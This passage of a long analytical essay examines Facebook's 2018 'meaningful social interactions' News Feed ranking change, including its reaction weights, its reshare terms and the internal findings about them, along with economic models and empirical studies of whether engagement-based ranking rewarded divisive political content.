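Suppose a follower has a 1% chance of resharing a political party's post without adding text, and the reshared post would draw two significant comments from the follower's friends. The reshare adds 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 to the score, while the comments add 0.01 × 2 × 30 = 0.6, or 12 times as much. This example is invented, and Hagey and Horwitz don't report how large the real term was. It illustrates how a small chance of a reshare can outweigh everything else about a post.

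A family photo can do well without downstream MSI because friends comment on it directly. Newspapers and politicians are in a different position, because most of a Page's followers don't know its owner, and Facebook was trying to reward conversation between people who know each other. Mosseri had told Pages that they would lose least if their posts prompted such conversations. An obvious way for that to happen is for a follower to reshare a post and the follower's friends to respond. The reach of publishers and politicians therefore probably depended a great deal on how readily one reshare of a post led to another. This seems inconsistent with the survey, in which many people had put a low value on being reshared.

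Reshares can also carry a post to people who have no connection with its author. Facebook's researchers noted in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". That is a correlation, and such posts might spread by resharing under any formula, but a formula that includes downstream MSI pushes them further.

### What Facebook found in the first year

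The change did part of what Facebook wanted. According to Hagey and Horwitz, tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the "free fall" in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. A research note of 6 November 2019, which Metz read, was more favourable, describing MSI as "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018, including likes and comments between users, daily users and revenue.

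Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt that the quality of their feeds had decreased. These surveys can't separate the effect of the new ranking from that of everything else that happened to Facebook that year. One memo did find that content shared by close connections was more trustworthy, and more meaningful to users, than content from distant acquaintances. According to Hagey and Horwitz, the effects of giving comments and reshares so much weight outweighed this benefit.

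In November 2018 a Facebook researcher wrote a memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage? Posts that generate negative comments get more clicks". The researcher found that among posts linking to BuzzFeed, those with more negative comments got more clicks on the link. The pattern held when the analysis was extended to 13 other popular publishers and domains. This is evidence that publishers had a reason to provoke people, but not that MSI created the pattern, because the memo, as Metz describes it, did not compare the old ranking with the new one. The researcher predicted that some publishers would respond by provoking people, and by then publishers and political parties were complaining to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded provocation.

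The press accounts seem to contradict each other on whether people spent more or less time on Facebook. They involve three different documents.

The best-known figure comes from Facebook (2018), which reported on 31 January 2018 that changes made in the previous quarter, including showing fewer viral videos, had reduced time spent by roughly 50 million hours a day. In Facebook's *META Q4 2017 Earnings Call*, Zuckerberg put the reduction at about 5%. That is about two minutes a day for each of the 1.40 billion daily users reported in Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage*. Reuters pointed out that the reduction came before Facebook announced the News Feed changes, so it can't measure the effect of MSI.

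Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, based on memos about the August 2018 tests. Metz reports that time in the News Feed increased, based on the November 2019 note about 2018 as a whole. Both may be right, because time on the platform includes time outside the News Feed and could fall even as News Feed time rose. Facebook had also started putting more recommended video back into some countries' feeds by the autumn, which would have raised the full-year figure. Neither account gives the size of the change.

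### How Facebook revised the formula

Facebook's return to video began with India. In April 2018 the company found that relying on MSI was "hurting" its number of daily Android users there, and staff thought it could make up the loss by recommending more videos. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries for a "more balanced strategy" of MSI and video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased sessions, and that improving the ranking of public content was a better strategy. This weakened the business case for MSI about a year after its launch, but Facebook still used it as a test that proposed fixes had to pass.

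The most important of those fixes concerned downstream MSI. In early tests, Facebook reduced the term for civic and health posts, and less false content spread. It made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, then proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend it to other posts. According to her April 2020 memo, he was open to testing the idea but didn't think the company could "go broad" with it. "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", she wrote. This condition was hard to meet because MSI counts comments and reshares, so a change that stops posts from going viral tends to lower it, whether or not the lost interactions were worth having.

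A cut that covered only civic and health posts depended on software to recognise them. In Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal note, staff explained that the software missed many civic posts in countries at risk of violence. They planned to remove the downstream term for all content in most of the highest-risk countries, but not the United States, and to compare this with two other ways of slowing reshares. The test would run for a month, with 3% of users divided among the three conditions and 1% in a control group. Staff credited the existing civic and health cut with "proven effects on misinformation" but didn't give the size of those effects.

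The weight on the "angry" reaction took longer to change. At launch it was worth 5 points, like the other emoji reactions, although one employee had already warned that favouring "controversial" posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. Merrill and Oremus reported the changes that followed. Facebook cut all the reactions to 4 points in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed several times that year to weight the reactions differently, but the company was reluctant to judge one emotion against another. In 2020 Facebook cut all the reactions to 1.5 points, and that September it approved a weight of zero for "angry" alone. Metz found that staff had discussed with the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

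After Facebook cut the weight of "angry" reactions to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Activity probably held steady because angry reactions had contributed few points overall. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times, according to a 2020 document, so at 1.5 points each, angry reactions added only about 1% as many points as likes did. But they were much more common on the posts that Facebook was trying to hold back. Some of the improvement may have come from other changes in the same overhaul. For example, Facebook raised "love" to 2 points and stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 points and were a common way to game the ranking.

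High weights could also defeat Facebook's safeguards. When its software classified a post as harmful, the company could halve the post's score, which was usually enough to push it well down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. A few posts scored as high as a billion, and halving their scores still left them at the top. The weight on live video went as high as 600 until Facebook capped it at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

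Facebook publicly responded to the leak by denying that a ranking change could be "the source of the world's divisions". Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* printed a statement in which a spokesperson said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, and that engaging with friends and family was better for people than the alternative. Both points may be true, but Facebook was answering a broader accusation than the one its data scientists had made. They had written of "unhealthy side effects" on public content such as politics and news. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to addressing this when he told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to limit the damage.

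In August 2021, shortly before the leak became public, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Backstrom said that for sensitive topics such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement had outweighed the benefits. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes the 2018 release as part of a longer series of changes, in which Facebook later showed civic content less often and stopped recommending civic and political groups.

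## Why would rewarding comments and reshares favour divisive posts?

Facebook's 2018 formula had no term for politics and ignored the content of comments. Economists and computer scientists have modelled several ways such a formula could still favour divisive posts. People with strong views may share more than others, users may share more freely when their audience agrees with them, and publishers may supply whatever ranks well.

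### When people with strong views share the most

Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio's *Ranking for engagement* (2026) models a platform that ranks news items by popularity. Suppose the items are about how much good a vaccine does, and the true answer is some number. Users' opinions and the items' positions both follow bell curves centred on that number, so most people and most items are close to the truth.

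Users arrive one at a time, and each opens one item. Before opening it, they can see only which side of a midpoint it falls on, and most tend to choose items on their own side. They are also more likely to open items near the top of the list. After reading, some users endorse the item by liking or sharing it, but only if its position is within half a standard deviation of their own. A click alone adds 1 to the item's popularity, and a click followed by an endorsement adds 1 + η. The platform then reorders the list for the next user. The model is meant to show what happens when a platform raises the ranking weight η (eta).

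The result depends on who does the endorsing. In the simplest version of the model, a user whose opinion lies z standard deviations from the midpoint is willing to endorse items with probability

1 − e^(−z²/2)

Willingness to endorse is zero at the midpoint, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two, but few people are two standard deviations out. The number of endorsements from each position is this willingness multiplied by the number of people there, and it peaks about 1.2 standard deviations either side of the midpoint. The items that gain most from a higher η are therefore clearly partisan, but not the most extreme.

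Let μ be the chance that a reader endorses a particular item, m the average of that chance over all items, and M the number of items. The item's expected share of all popularity, before its place in the list has any effect, is

share = (1 + ημ) / (M(1 + ηm) + η(μ − m))

The table applies this to an invented list of 20 items with an average endorsement rate of 0.2:

| Weight on endorsements (η) | Divisive item (μ = 0.3) | Moderate item (μ = 0.1) |
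|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.066 | 0.034 |
| 30 | 0.070 | 0.029 |
| No upper limit | 0.073 | 0.026 |

When η, the weight on endorsements, is zero, the two items each get a share of one twentieth. As η rises, the divisive item's lead grows smoothly, with no threshold, and most of the change comes at low values of η. Once endorsements far outweigh clicks, the shares depend almost entirely on how often readers endorse each item, so raising η further makes little difference. These are long-run averages, so they don't show how quickly a feed would shift after the weight changed.

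The formula gives an item's popularity. To derive clicks from this, Germano and colleagues assume that an item's average rank improves linearly with its popularity share, which their simulations support. Clicks then also rise linearly with the share. A higher η increases total engagement, the average distance between what people read and the truth, and the gap between what the two sides read. When a simulation raised η from 0 to 100, the average distance from the truth rose from 2.4 to 3.6 and the gap between the sides from 1.8 to 2.8, in the model's units.

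The size of these effects depends heavily on how much readers favour the top of the list. In Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio's 2025 working paper, each place higher multiplies the chance of a click by a factor between 1 and 2. The equation in the 2026 version spreads that factor over the whole list, so the top item of 20 gets less than twice as many clicks as an otherwise similar item at the bottom. Both versions report the same simulation results, but under the 2026 equation the distance from the truth could rise from 2.4 to only about 2.7, even if the list ranked items exactly by how extreme they were. The simulation therefore probably used the 2025 equation, and the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

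### When the same weight makes people better informed

The effect reverses if everyone is equally willing to endorse what they agree with. Most people in this model are close to the truth, so most endorsements then go to accurate items, and a higher η moves those items up. Popularity then pools what many people know, as it can with restaurant reviews. In the simulation of this case, the distance from the truth fell from 2.4 to 1.7 and the gap between the sides fell from 1.8 to 1.3.

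The argument against rewarding endorsements depends on evidence that people with strong views share more, at least when the subject is politics. Germano and colleagues rely mainly on a 2015 study by Bakshy and colleagues of more than 10 million American Facebook users. Users at the two ideological ends shared a disproportionate amount of the political and national news, but not of the sport and entertainment news. If Facebook simply had few moderate users, both kinds of news would show the pattern. Germano and colleagues also cite work by Braghieri and colleagues, who found that extreme articles were about four times as likely as others to get at least 100 shares. Ranking may have caused some of this difference, because Facebook was already choosing what people saw and could share.

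A second assumption is that the truth lies in the middle. Germano and colleagues also consider a case where it lies far to one side of the midpoint that people use to sort items. Many users are then close to the truth and far from the midpoint, which makes them both well informed and keen to share, so a higher η helps accurate items. In the model, rewarding endorsements favours items that committed people like, but whether those items are false depends on the subject.

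The model also leaves out hostile comments, because its users respond only to items they agree with. Facebook's formula gave comments more points than any other common interaction, and a post that infuriated the other side could earn points from its opponents as well as its supporters. Adding hostile comments to the model would probably strengthen the result, since posts far from the middle would have more opponents to provoke.

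In an extended version of the model, the platform personalises rankings by giving the left and the right separate lists and discounting clicks and endorsements from the other side. A larger discount increases engagement and polarisation but hardly changes misinformation, because readers replace items on the other side with items on their own side that are equally far from the truth.

### A tax on likes and shares

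If η is zero, a user's likes affect nobody else. Once they count towards ranking, a small number of very active people influence what everyone else sees. Germano and colleagues treat this as an economist would treat pollution and propose an "engagement tax", a fee that the platform pays on each endorsement. If t is the fee, the platform chooses η to maximise

clicks + endorsements − t × endorsements

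Endorsements rise with η, so the fee makes a high η less profitable. A regulator could count likes and shares without deciding which posts were false or telling the platform how to rank posts.

But in the model, a tax changes the platform's choice of η only if it is large enough. Each user opens exactly one item, so the total number of clicks never changes, and the platform in effect maximises (1 − t) × endorsements. Its best choice is still the highest possible η if t is below 1, meaning that the fee is less than an endorsement is worth to the platform, and zero if t is above 1. For a modest tax to produce a modest reduction, a high η would have to harm the platform in some other way, such as by driving away users or prompting advertisers to object.

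A uniform tax would also discourage platforms from using endorsements where they help people find good information. Germano and colleagues suggest that the tax could apply only to subjects such as politics and health, but regulators would then have to classify posts by subject. They also warn that a platform might make up for lost engagement by personalising its lists more, which would increase polarisation again.

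### Sharing among people who agree

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2024), in *A Model of Online Misinformation*, don't assume that people with strong views are keener to share. In their model, the decision to share depends partly on how the audience will react. A user who receives an article can share it, ignore it or "dislike" it, which includes criticising it in a comment. Only sharing passes the article on. The payoff from sharing is

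payoff = value of the article + κ × (number of reshares) − d × (number of dislikes)

The value is positive if the article is true and negative if it contains misinformation. κ (kappa) measures how much people enjoy being reshared, and d measures how much they mind being criticised.

Users know how reliable a given kind of article usually is, but not whether a particular article is true, so they judge it partly by whether it fits what they already believe. Suppose an article argues that the right-wing candidate is better qualified, and 40% of such articles are true. True articles favour the better candidate 80% of the time, and misleading ones 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, a user who was 80% sure that the right-wing candidate was better will put the chance that the article is true at 54%. A user who was 20% sure will put it at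 26%.

Acemoglu and colleagues call content more divisive if its message is more closely tied to which side is right. If true articles favoured the better candidate 90% of the time and misleading ones 10%, the same two readers would put the chance that the article is true at 65% and 19%. The first reader becomes more likely to share the article, and the second to criticise it.

The effect of this disagreement depends on homophily, the degree to which people are connected with, and shown content from, others who share their views. Take a user with ten contacts. Suppose that each contact who agrees with the user has a 30% chance of resharing the article and a 5% chance of disliking it, while each opponent has a 2% chance of resharing it and a 40% chance of disliking it. If a reshare is worth 1 point and a dislike costs 1 point, the audience's expected contribution to the payoff is:

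| Contacts | Expected reshares | Expected dislikes | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 who agree, 5 opponents | 1.60 | 2.25 | −0.65 |
| 9 who agree, 1 opponent | 2.72 | 0.85 | +1.87 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a user who would not share an article with a mixed audience might share it among friends. If other people become more likely to share, each user can expect more reshares, which makes sharing more attractive.

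Homophily can also reduce engagement, because an article that circulates among like-minded people is less likely to reach anyone else. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that greater homophily increases engagement with unreliable articles, because the weaker fear of criticism outweighs the smaller audience, but reduces engagement with reliable ones, for which the smaller audience matters more. Divisiveness likewise increases engagement with unreliable articles in a sufficiently homophilous network, but reduces engagement with reliable ones in a mixed network, where opponents will criticise them.

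A platform that wants as many people as possible to share each article would therefore show articles below some level of reliability only within like-minded groups, and show the rest as widely as it could. That threshold would be higher for more divisive content and in more polarised societies. A rule that simply required more mixing between these groups could backfire unless regulators calibrated it carefully, because the effect of homophily depends on the article. Removing false articles carries a different risk, because users may trust the remaining ones more.

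Shaw's *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* (2025) tested these predictions on Facebook data and added a result to the theory. In a more homophilous network, people become more inclined to share their own side's articles when they see them, even if nobody's beliefs have changed, because they expect a friendlier reception. Shaw calls this an "agitation bubble", as distinct from a filter bubble, in which people see more of what they agree with.

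All of this is hard to apply to a change in ranking weights, because the model has no such weights. In the model, the platform directly chooses who sees whose posts for each article, whereas real users choose many of their own contacts. The closest match in Facebook's 2018 formula is the set of multipliers that reduced the value of interactions between strangers or members of the same group. These multipliers plausibly increased homophily, since friends tend to be more alike than strangers.

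The weight on comments is harder to fit into the model. In the model, a critic stops the article from spreading further along that path and embarrasses the person who shared it. On Facebook, criticism might still have discouraged the person who shared the post, but the points it earned would also have helped the post reach more people. The model also assumes that everyone knows how reliable each article is and reasons perfectly. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that outrage and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, play a large part in real sharing, but leave them for later work.

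### When publishers compete for rank

Both models so far take the supply of articles as given. In the "exposure game" of Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, producers decide what to make, and each wants the largest possible share of users' attention. The recommender represents every user and every item as a list of numbers and scores how well the two match. The chance that it shows a user item i, which has score sᵢ, is

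chance = e^(sᵢ/τ) / (e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ) + … + e^(sₙ/τ))

The number τ (tau) controls how much the system favours the best match. If two items score 0.9 and 0.5 for some user, the better match gets 98% of the exposure when τ is 0.1, but only 60% when τ is 1. Engineers might raise τ to show people less obvious choices and learn from their reactions.

In this game, more exploration (a higher τ) discourages variety. When τ is low, a producer who serves a small group well can count on reaching it, so it makes sense to specialise. At a high τ, the system often shows that group something else and shows the specialist's work to people who don't want it, so producers do better by appealing to the average user. Hron and colleagues simulated 10 and 100 producers using real data on film ratings and music listening. At a τ of 1, the producers converged on nearly identical items in both cases. With other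 settings, there may be no stable outcome in which each producer makes a single item, so producers could keep adjusting to one another indefinitely.

The game shows that a technical setting can change what is worth producing even if users' tastes stay the same. It has no comments, reshares or politics, so it can't show on its own that Facebook's change encouraged divisive posts. The same reasoning applies to the popularity model of Germano and colleagues if one publisher can choose its position while the others stay put. Its clicks rise with its endorsement rate, so its best position is the one that attracts the most endorsements, about 1.2 standard deviations from the middle. This position is the same for any weight η above zero, but a higher weight increases the clicks gained by moving there. If many publishers moved there, they would divide the same readers, and some might do better elsewhere.

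Real publishers would probably move more slowly and less accurately than the producers in the exposure game, who know everything about the system and its users, have equal skill and can place their work exactly where they want. Facebook's publishers didn't have the weights and had to infer them from how their posts performed. The game also fixes the total amount of attention, whereas Facebook changed its formula partly to get people to interact more.

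Hron and colleagues propose that platforms run simulations like theirs before releasing a change, since A/B tests largely miss how content producers will respond. The accuracy of a simulation's forecast depends on how well the simulation describes those producers. Hron and colleagues couldn't properly check their simulation because academics have little access to the platforms.

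## Did publishers and politicians change what they posted?

Publishers and political parties told Facebook that its 2018 formula had pushed them towards harsher posts. Counts of posts only partly support this claim. European parties' posts became more negative between 2014 and 2019, but the figures don't show whether the shift happened in 2018. The pages and groups that Americans follow became more political after the formula's release, apparently because they posted less about other topics.

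### What publishers and parties told Facebook

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive posts were going viral, which gave publishers a reason to make more of them. His example, which Hagey and Horwitz recount, was a BuzzFeed list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals struggled. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

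Two Facebook researchers described the parties' complaints in an internal report in April 2019, after talking to European politicians. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and attributed the change to the new ranking. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers had heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India. According to CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*, a Facebook researcher wrote in December 2019 that users were also posting "ever more outrageous things" to get comments and reactions.

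These are self-reports, and many came from people who had lost reach and wanted it back. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. A publisher that loses traffic is more likely to persuade Facebook by saying the ranking harms society than by saying it harms the publisher. A party's staff may also prefer to blame software for their own decision to attack. The 80% figure is an estimate by a party the report didn't name, so outsiders can't check it against the party's posts.

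But some of those who benefited from the ranking described it the same way. Tomasz Grabarczyk, who ran social media for Poland's far-right Confederation party, called it a "hate algorithm" in an interview with The Washington Post and added that his party was good at emotional messages. Confederation had 664,000 followers, more than any other Polish party, but only 11 seats in parliament. Polskie Radio, citing NBC News, reported that a Facebook employee had described extremist parties in various countries celebrating the rewards for provocation. It is more believable that the ranking rewarded provocation because both winners and losers said so, but their agreement doesn't show how much anyone changed their posts in response.

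### Party posts in Poland, Europe and the United States

Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, counted Polish parties' public posts for The Washington Post. He found that negative posts were more likely to be widely shared after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. The kind of post that spread widely therefore seems to have changed roughly as the parties said.

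The posts themselves did not clearly follow the change in formula. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, turned more negative in 2015, when it lost elections and long before the new formula. Law and Justice, the governing party, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages, and he pointed out that much of the fighting happens elsewhere. For example, Law and Justice's main page did not carry the attacks on LGBT "ideology" that featured in its campaigns. A party can leave such attacks to its politicians and supporters.

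In a larger study covering 12 European countries, trained coders read 14,293 Facebook posts that parties published in the two weeks before the European Parliament elections of 2014 and 2019. Of these, 6,100 came from 111 parties in 2014 and 8,193 came from 116 parties in 2019.

| Share of party posts containing | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals to fear or anger | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Attacks on opponents | 5.3% | 7.2% |
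| Dramatisation | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Populist content | 4.0% | 6.2% |

All four became more common. Conservative parties changed most. They resembled centrist parties in 2014 but were far more negative and populist than them by 2019. Even so, fewer than one post in twelve appealed to fear or anger in 2019. This is far below 80%, but the coders looked for explicit signs of emotion, and a social media manager may call a post "negative" on much weaker grounds.

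Comparing two elections can't isolate a cause in 2018, because a jump that year, a jump in another year and a steady trend could all produce the same two measurements. If the share of fearful and angry posts rose by the same amount every month from May 2014 to May 2019, nearly three-quarters of the rise came before Facebook announced its new formula, 44 months into that 60-month period. Between the elections, the refugee crisis of 2015 also boosted far-right parties across Europe, Facebook introduced emoji reactions in 2016, and video rose from 13% to 42% of party posts.

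The evidence from engagement with these posts is also inconclusive. Posts with negative emotion or dramatisation got extra shares by about the same margin in 2014 and 2019, so parties had a reason to write them well before 2018. Attacks on opponents brought significantly more shares and comments in 2019 but not in 2014, which fits the parties' complaint. But populist content brought extra engagement only in 2014.

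Researchers studying local parties in the United States could make a better comparison, between Facebook and Twitter. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes their study of posts from January 2016 to August 2021. By the autumn of 2018, engagement with local Republican pages had risen markedly on Facebook but not on Twitter. Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, said that the timing matched the ranking change but that nobody could establish the cause without seeing the algorithm. This finding again concerns the engagement that posts received, not what the parties posted. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* notes, in discussing this work, that local Democratic parties posted more often than Republican ones.

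### A decade of posts from the pages people follow

Data covering many years can distinguish patterns that data from two elections can't. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) recruited 1,115 American Facebook users through a survey company for *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*. Each user donated the list of public pages and groups they followed, which came to 251,220. The researchers could track only a tenth of these, chosen at random, and about 17,000 of those had posted. The resulting dataset contains 193 million posts from January 2012 to July 2023.

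A language model labelled every English and Spanish post as political or not. Its labels matched the researchers' own on 97% of the 500 posts they had labelled themselves. After they weighted the sample to match the population, political posts made up about 18% of what an average user could have seen from these sources. Nearly a third of all political posts appeared on pages and in groups that weren't about politics or news.

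To estimate the effect of a release, Zaman and colleagues needed a forecast of what would have happened without it. They used a Bayesian structural time-series model, which learns a series' level, slope and seasonal cycles from the years before the release, along with its relation to other series that the release should not affect. The model then projects the series past the release date, with a range of uncertainty. The effect over any period is

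effect = (total observed − total forecast) / total forecast

They applied this to the political share of posts and to the number of political posts, for three Facebook releases:

| Release | Political share, first year | Political share, four years | Number of political posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Friends and family", June 2016 | No significant change | +9.1% | +4.2% in the first year |
| MSI, January 2018 | +15.5% | +22.1% | Under 1% in every period |
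| Demotion of political content, early 2021 | No significant change | Series ends in 2023 | −0.4% to −0.6% |

The percentages are relative to the forecast. If the forecast share was 18%, an effect of 15.5% would raise it to 20.8%.

In the 2018 result, the political share rose a good deal while the number of political posts hardly changed, so the number of other posts must have fallen. For example, if the forecast was 18 political posts and 82 others, and the political share rose to 20.8% with the 18 unchanged, the total would fall to about 87. That would leave 69 other posts, 16% fewer than forecast.

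Zaman and colleagues attribute this to filtering. They say the new formula hid non-political posts that got little engagement, while political posts stayed visible because people argue about them. But their data record what pages and groups posted, regardless of how many people saw it, so hiding a post would not remove it from the count. The filtering explanation may be right about feeds, but it is an inference that these data can't test.

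A more direct reading is that some non-political pages and groups posted less, perhaps because fewer people were seeing their posts. That would be a supply response, though not the one Peretti described. Big brands and national news outlets probably didn't cut back in this way. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm* tracked 40 news organisations and 21 large non-news pages, such as Netflix and the National Football League, from 2016 to 2025. Both groups posted at a fairly steady rate, apart from a dip in non-news posts when Covid reached the United States. The weekly number of posts was also almost uncorrelated with the number of reactions they received. If large news publishers responded to changes in ranking, they changed what they posted, not how much.

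The forecast also has weaknesses. Participants donated lists of what they currently followed, so pages they had unfollowed years earlier are missing. The model also used overall activity as an input, on the assumption that the release did not affect it, which would be wrong if the release reduced total posting. Zaman and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as evidence of direction, not as precise estimates, because Facebook introduced changes gradually and their effects overlap.

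The overlap probably explains the odd result for 2016. That release appeared to have no effect on the political share for two years and then to raise it, but the new formula of January 2018 arrived 19 months into the four-year period. If the 2016 release had no effect on the share and the 2018 release raised it by 15.5% for the remaining 29 months, the four-year average would be about 9.4% above forecast, close to the 9.1% estimated for the 2016 release. The early rise in the number of political posts needs another explanation, and the presidential election five months after the release is an obvious candidate.

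In 2021 Facebook set out to show people less politics, and reactions to news posts fell steeply over the next three years, yet the political share of posts in this series did not change significantly. That would make sense if pages kept posting as before while Facebook showed their posts to fewer people. It is also a reason not to treat the 2018 figures as a measure of what users saw. The finding of no significant change isn't entirely secure, however, because the paper's appendix reports that in 2022 the political share was 13% below forecast for users aged 65 and over and 9% below for white users, which is hard to reconcile with no change overall.

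### Did the political share jump or climb?

The 2018 figures are yearly averages, so they can't show what happened within the first year. A jump of 15.5% in January 2018 that lasted until December would average 15.5%, and would suggest that the ranking had an immediate effect. A steady climb from zero in January to 31% in December would give the same average, but would suggest that the people running pages responded slowly.

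If the effect averaged 15.5% over the first year and 22.1% over all four, it must have averaged about 24% over the last three, assuming that the forecast stayed roughly level. A single step that stayed flat doesn't fit these figures. A gradual rise to 24% over nearly nine months, followed by a plateau, would fit them, but so would a jump to 15.5% followed by a later rise with a different cause, such as the pandemic or the 2020 election. Monthly estimates with their margins of error would help to distinguish between these two explanations.

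### Newspapers online and in print

A change in what publishers post is easier to attribute to Facebook's ranking when the same newsroom also publishes something Facebook doesn't rank. *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook* (Garz and Szucs, 2023) uses German newspapers' print editions for this comparison. It covers two earlier ranking changes, in December 2013 and August 2014, which favoured high-quality news over posts with little information. Afterwards, the political viewpoints in each newspaper's Facebook posts became less concentrated, by about half a standard deviation on the study's indices.

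A similar comparison covers major US newspapers in 2022, whose online headlines were on average more negative and more partisan than their print headlines. After Facebook announced in July 2022 that it had reduced political content in people's feeds, the online headlines moved significantly closer to the print ones in political slant, but the gap in negativity did not change. Newspapers apparently adjusted their partisan wording to what Facebook rewarded, while their negative wording either depended on something else, such as readers' tastes, or was slower to change.

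Neither comparison tests the 2018 formula, but both make it more plausible that publishers respond to ranking. The German case also shows that the response can be an improvement. Both comparisons may understate the response, because editors can carry habits they learned online into print.

### How feedback teaches people what to post

*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether likes and shares teach people to express outrage. The researchers collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users and trained software to detect moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They related each user's outrage on a given day to the likes and shares their outraged tweets received the day before. They adjusted for how often people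 tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets got.

When users got twice their usual number of likes and shares for an outraged tweet, they expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. The effect was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked. It was also weaker among people in ideologically extreme networks, who expressed more outrage to begin with.

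These figures are correlations, and a scandal that runs for several days could raise both the feedback and the outrage. Brady and colleagues therefore ran two experiments on a simulated Twitter, with 120 people in each. Participants were told to collect as many likes as possible and chose 30 times between posting an outraged political tweet and a neutral one. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and the odds of choosing one rose by about 10% with each choice. Participants who had first scrolled through a feed full of outrage were more likely to choose outraged tweets from the start and learned less from the likes.

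In the second experiment, some participants got more likes for neutral tweets, and they learned to post those instead. So feedback teaches people to post whatever the audience and the ranking reward, whether or not it expresses outrage, which is why a change in the formula could matter. *From likes to trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) similarly argues that likes teach people to share attention-grabbing content even when it is false, and proposes an added incentive to share accurate information.

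Learning was easier in the experiments than it is in real life, because participants were trying to get likes and were rewarded consistently. The Twitter data also didn't include a change in ranking. Still, with gradual learning of this kind, a sudden change in the ranking weights would gradually change what people post. A political party whose staff watch the numbers all day would probably adjust faster than an ordinary user.

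The users who give posters feedback may also be unrepresentative. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes a later experiment by Brady and others on the social network Bluesky. Ranking by engagement showed people more moral and emotional posts, but they did not interact with those posts any more than people with other feeds did. Small groups of users posted most of the extreme content and produced most of the reactions to it. Posters may therefore be learning from those groups what to write for everyone else.

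The mix of posts can also change without anyone learning to post differently, because some posters gain an audience while others give up. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) describes ranking as a "selection environment" that rewards some messages, teaches posters what spreads and gradually changes what is available to everyone. His article is a commentary, but the idea of selection accounts for changes that a study of individual posters would miss.

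Two cases from 2018 and 2019 fit this description. Topix, a site known for its local forums, lost 53% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, and its owners sold it the following year. Confederation formed in late 2018 and won 7% of the Polish vote a year later. Grabarczyk attributed "70%" of that result to Facebook, though he had reason to exaggerate the effect of his own work, and the party also had unusually young and active supporters. Because Confederation didn't exist before the new formula, it can't have changed its posts in response, and a before-and-after count of established parties would leave it out.

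## Did the news that circulated on Facebook change?

In early 2018, news sharing on Facebook shifted from outlets the public trusted more toward outlets it trusted less, and people became more willing to share news from their own political side. The studies disagree about how long these changes lasted, and the one that measured visits to news sites found no clear loss of traffic from the 2018 release. The largest change in how much news people saw came between 2021 and 2024, when Facebook deliberately showed them less of it.

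Two of the studies use a dataset that Facebook's parent company, Meta, released to academics. It contains monthly counts of views, clicks and shares for links that users had shared publicly about 100 or more times. Shaw used it to follow 35 large US outlets, and Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, followed 1,231 news websites. Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, counted the visits that news sites received from Facebook and from Twitter. Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, studied the pages of local parties. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* covers the pages of news outlets.

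| Study | Outcome | Sample | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw | Shares of links, whoever posted them | 811,104 articles from 35 US outlets | January 2017 to January 2019 |
| Fraxanet and colleagues | Clicks, shares and other engagement with links | 1,231 news websites | January 2017 to December 2020 |
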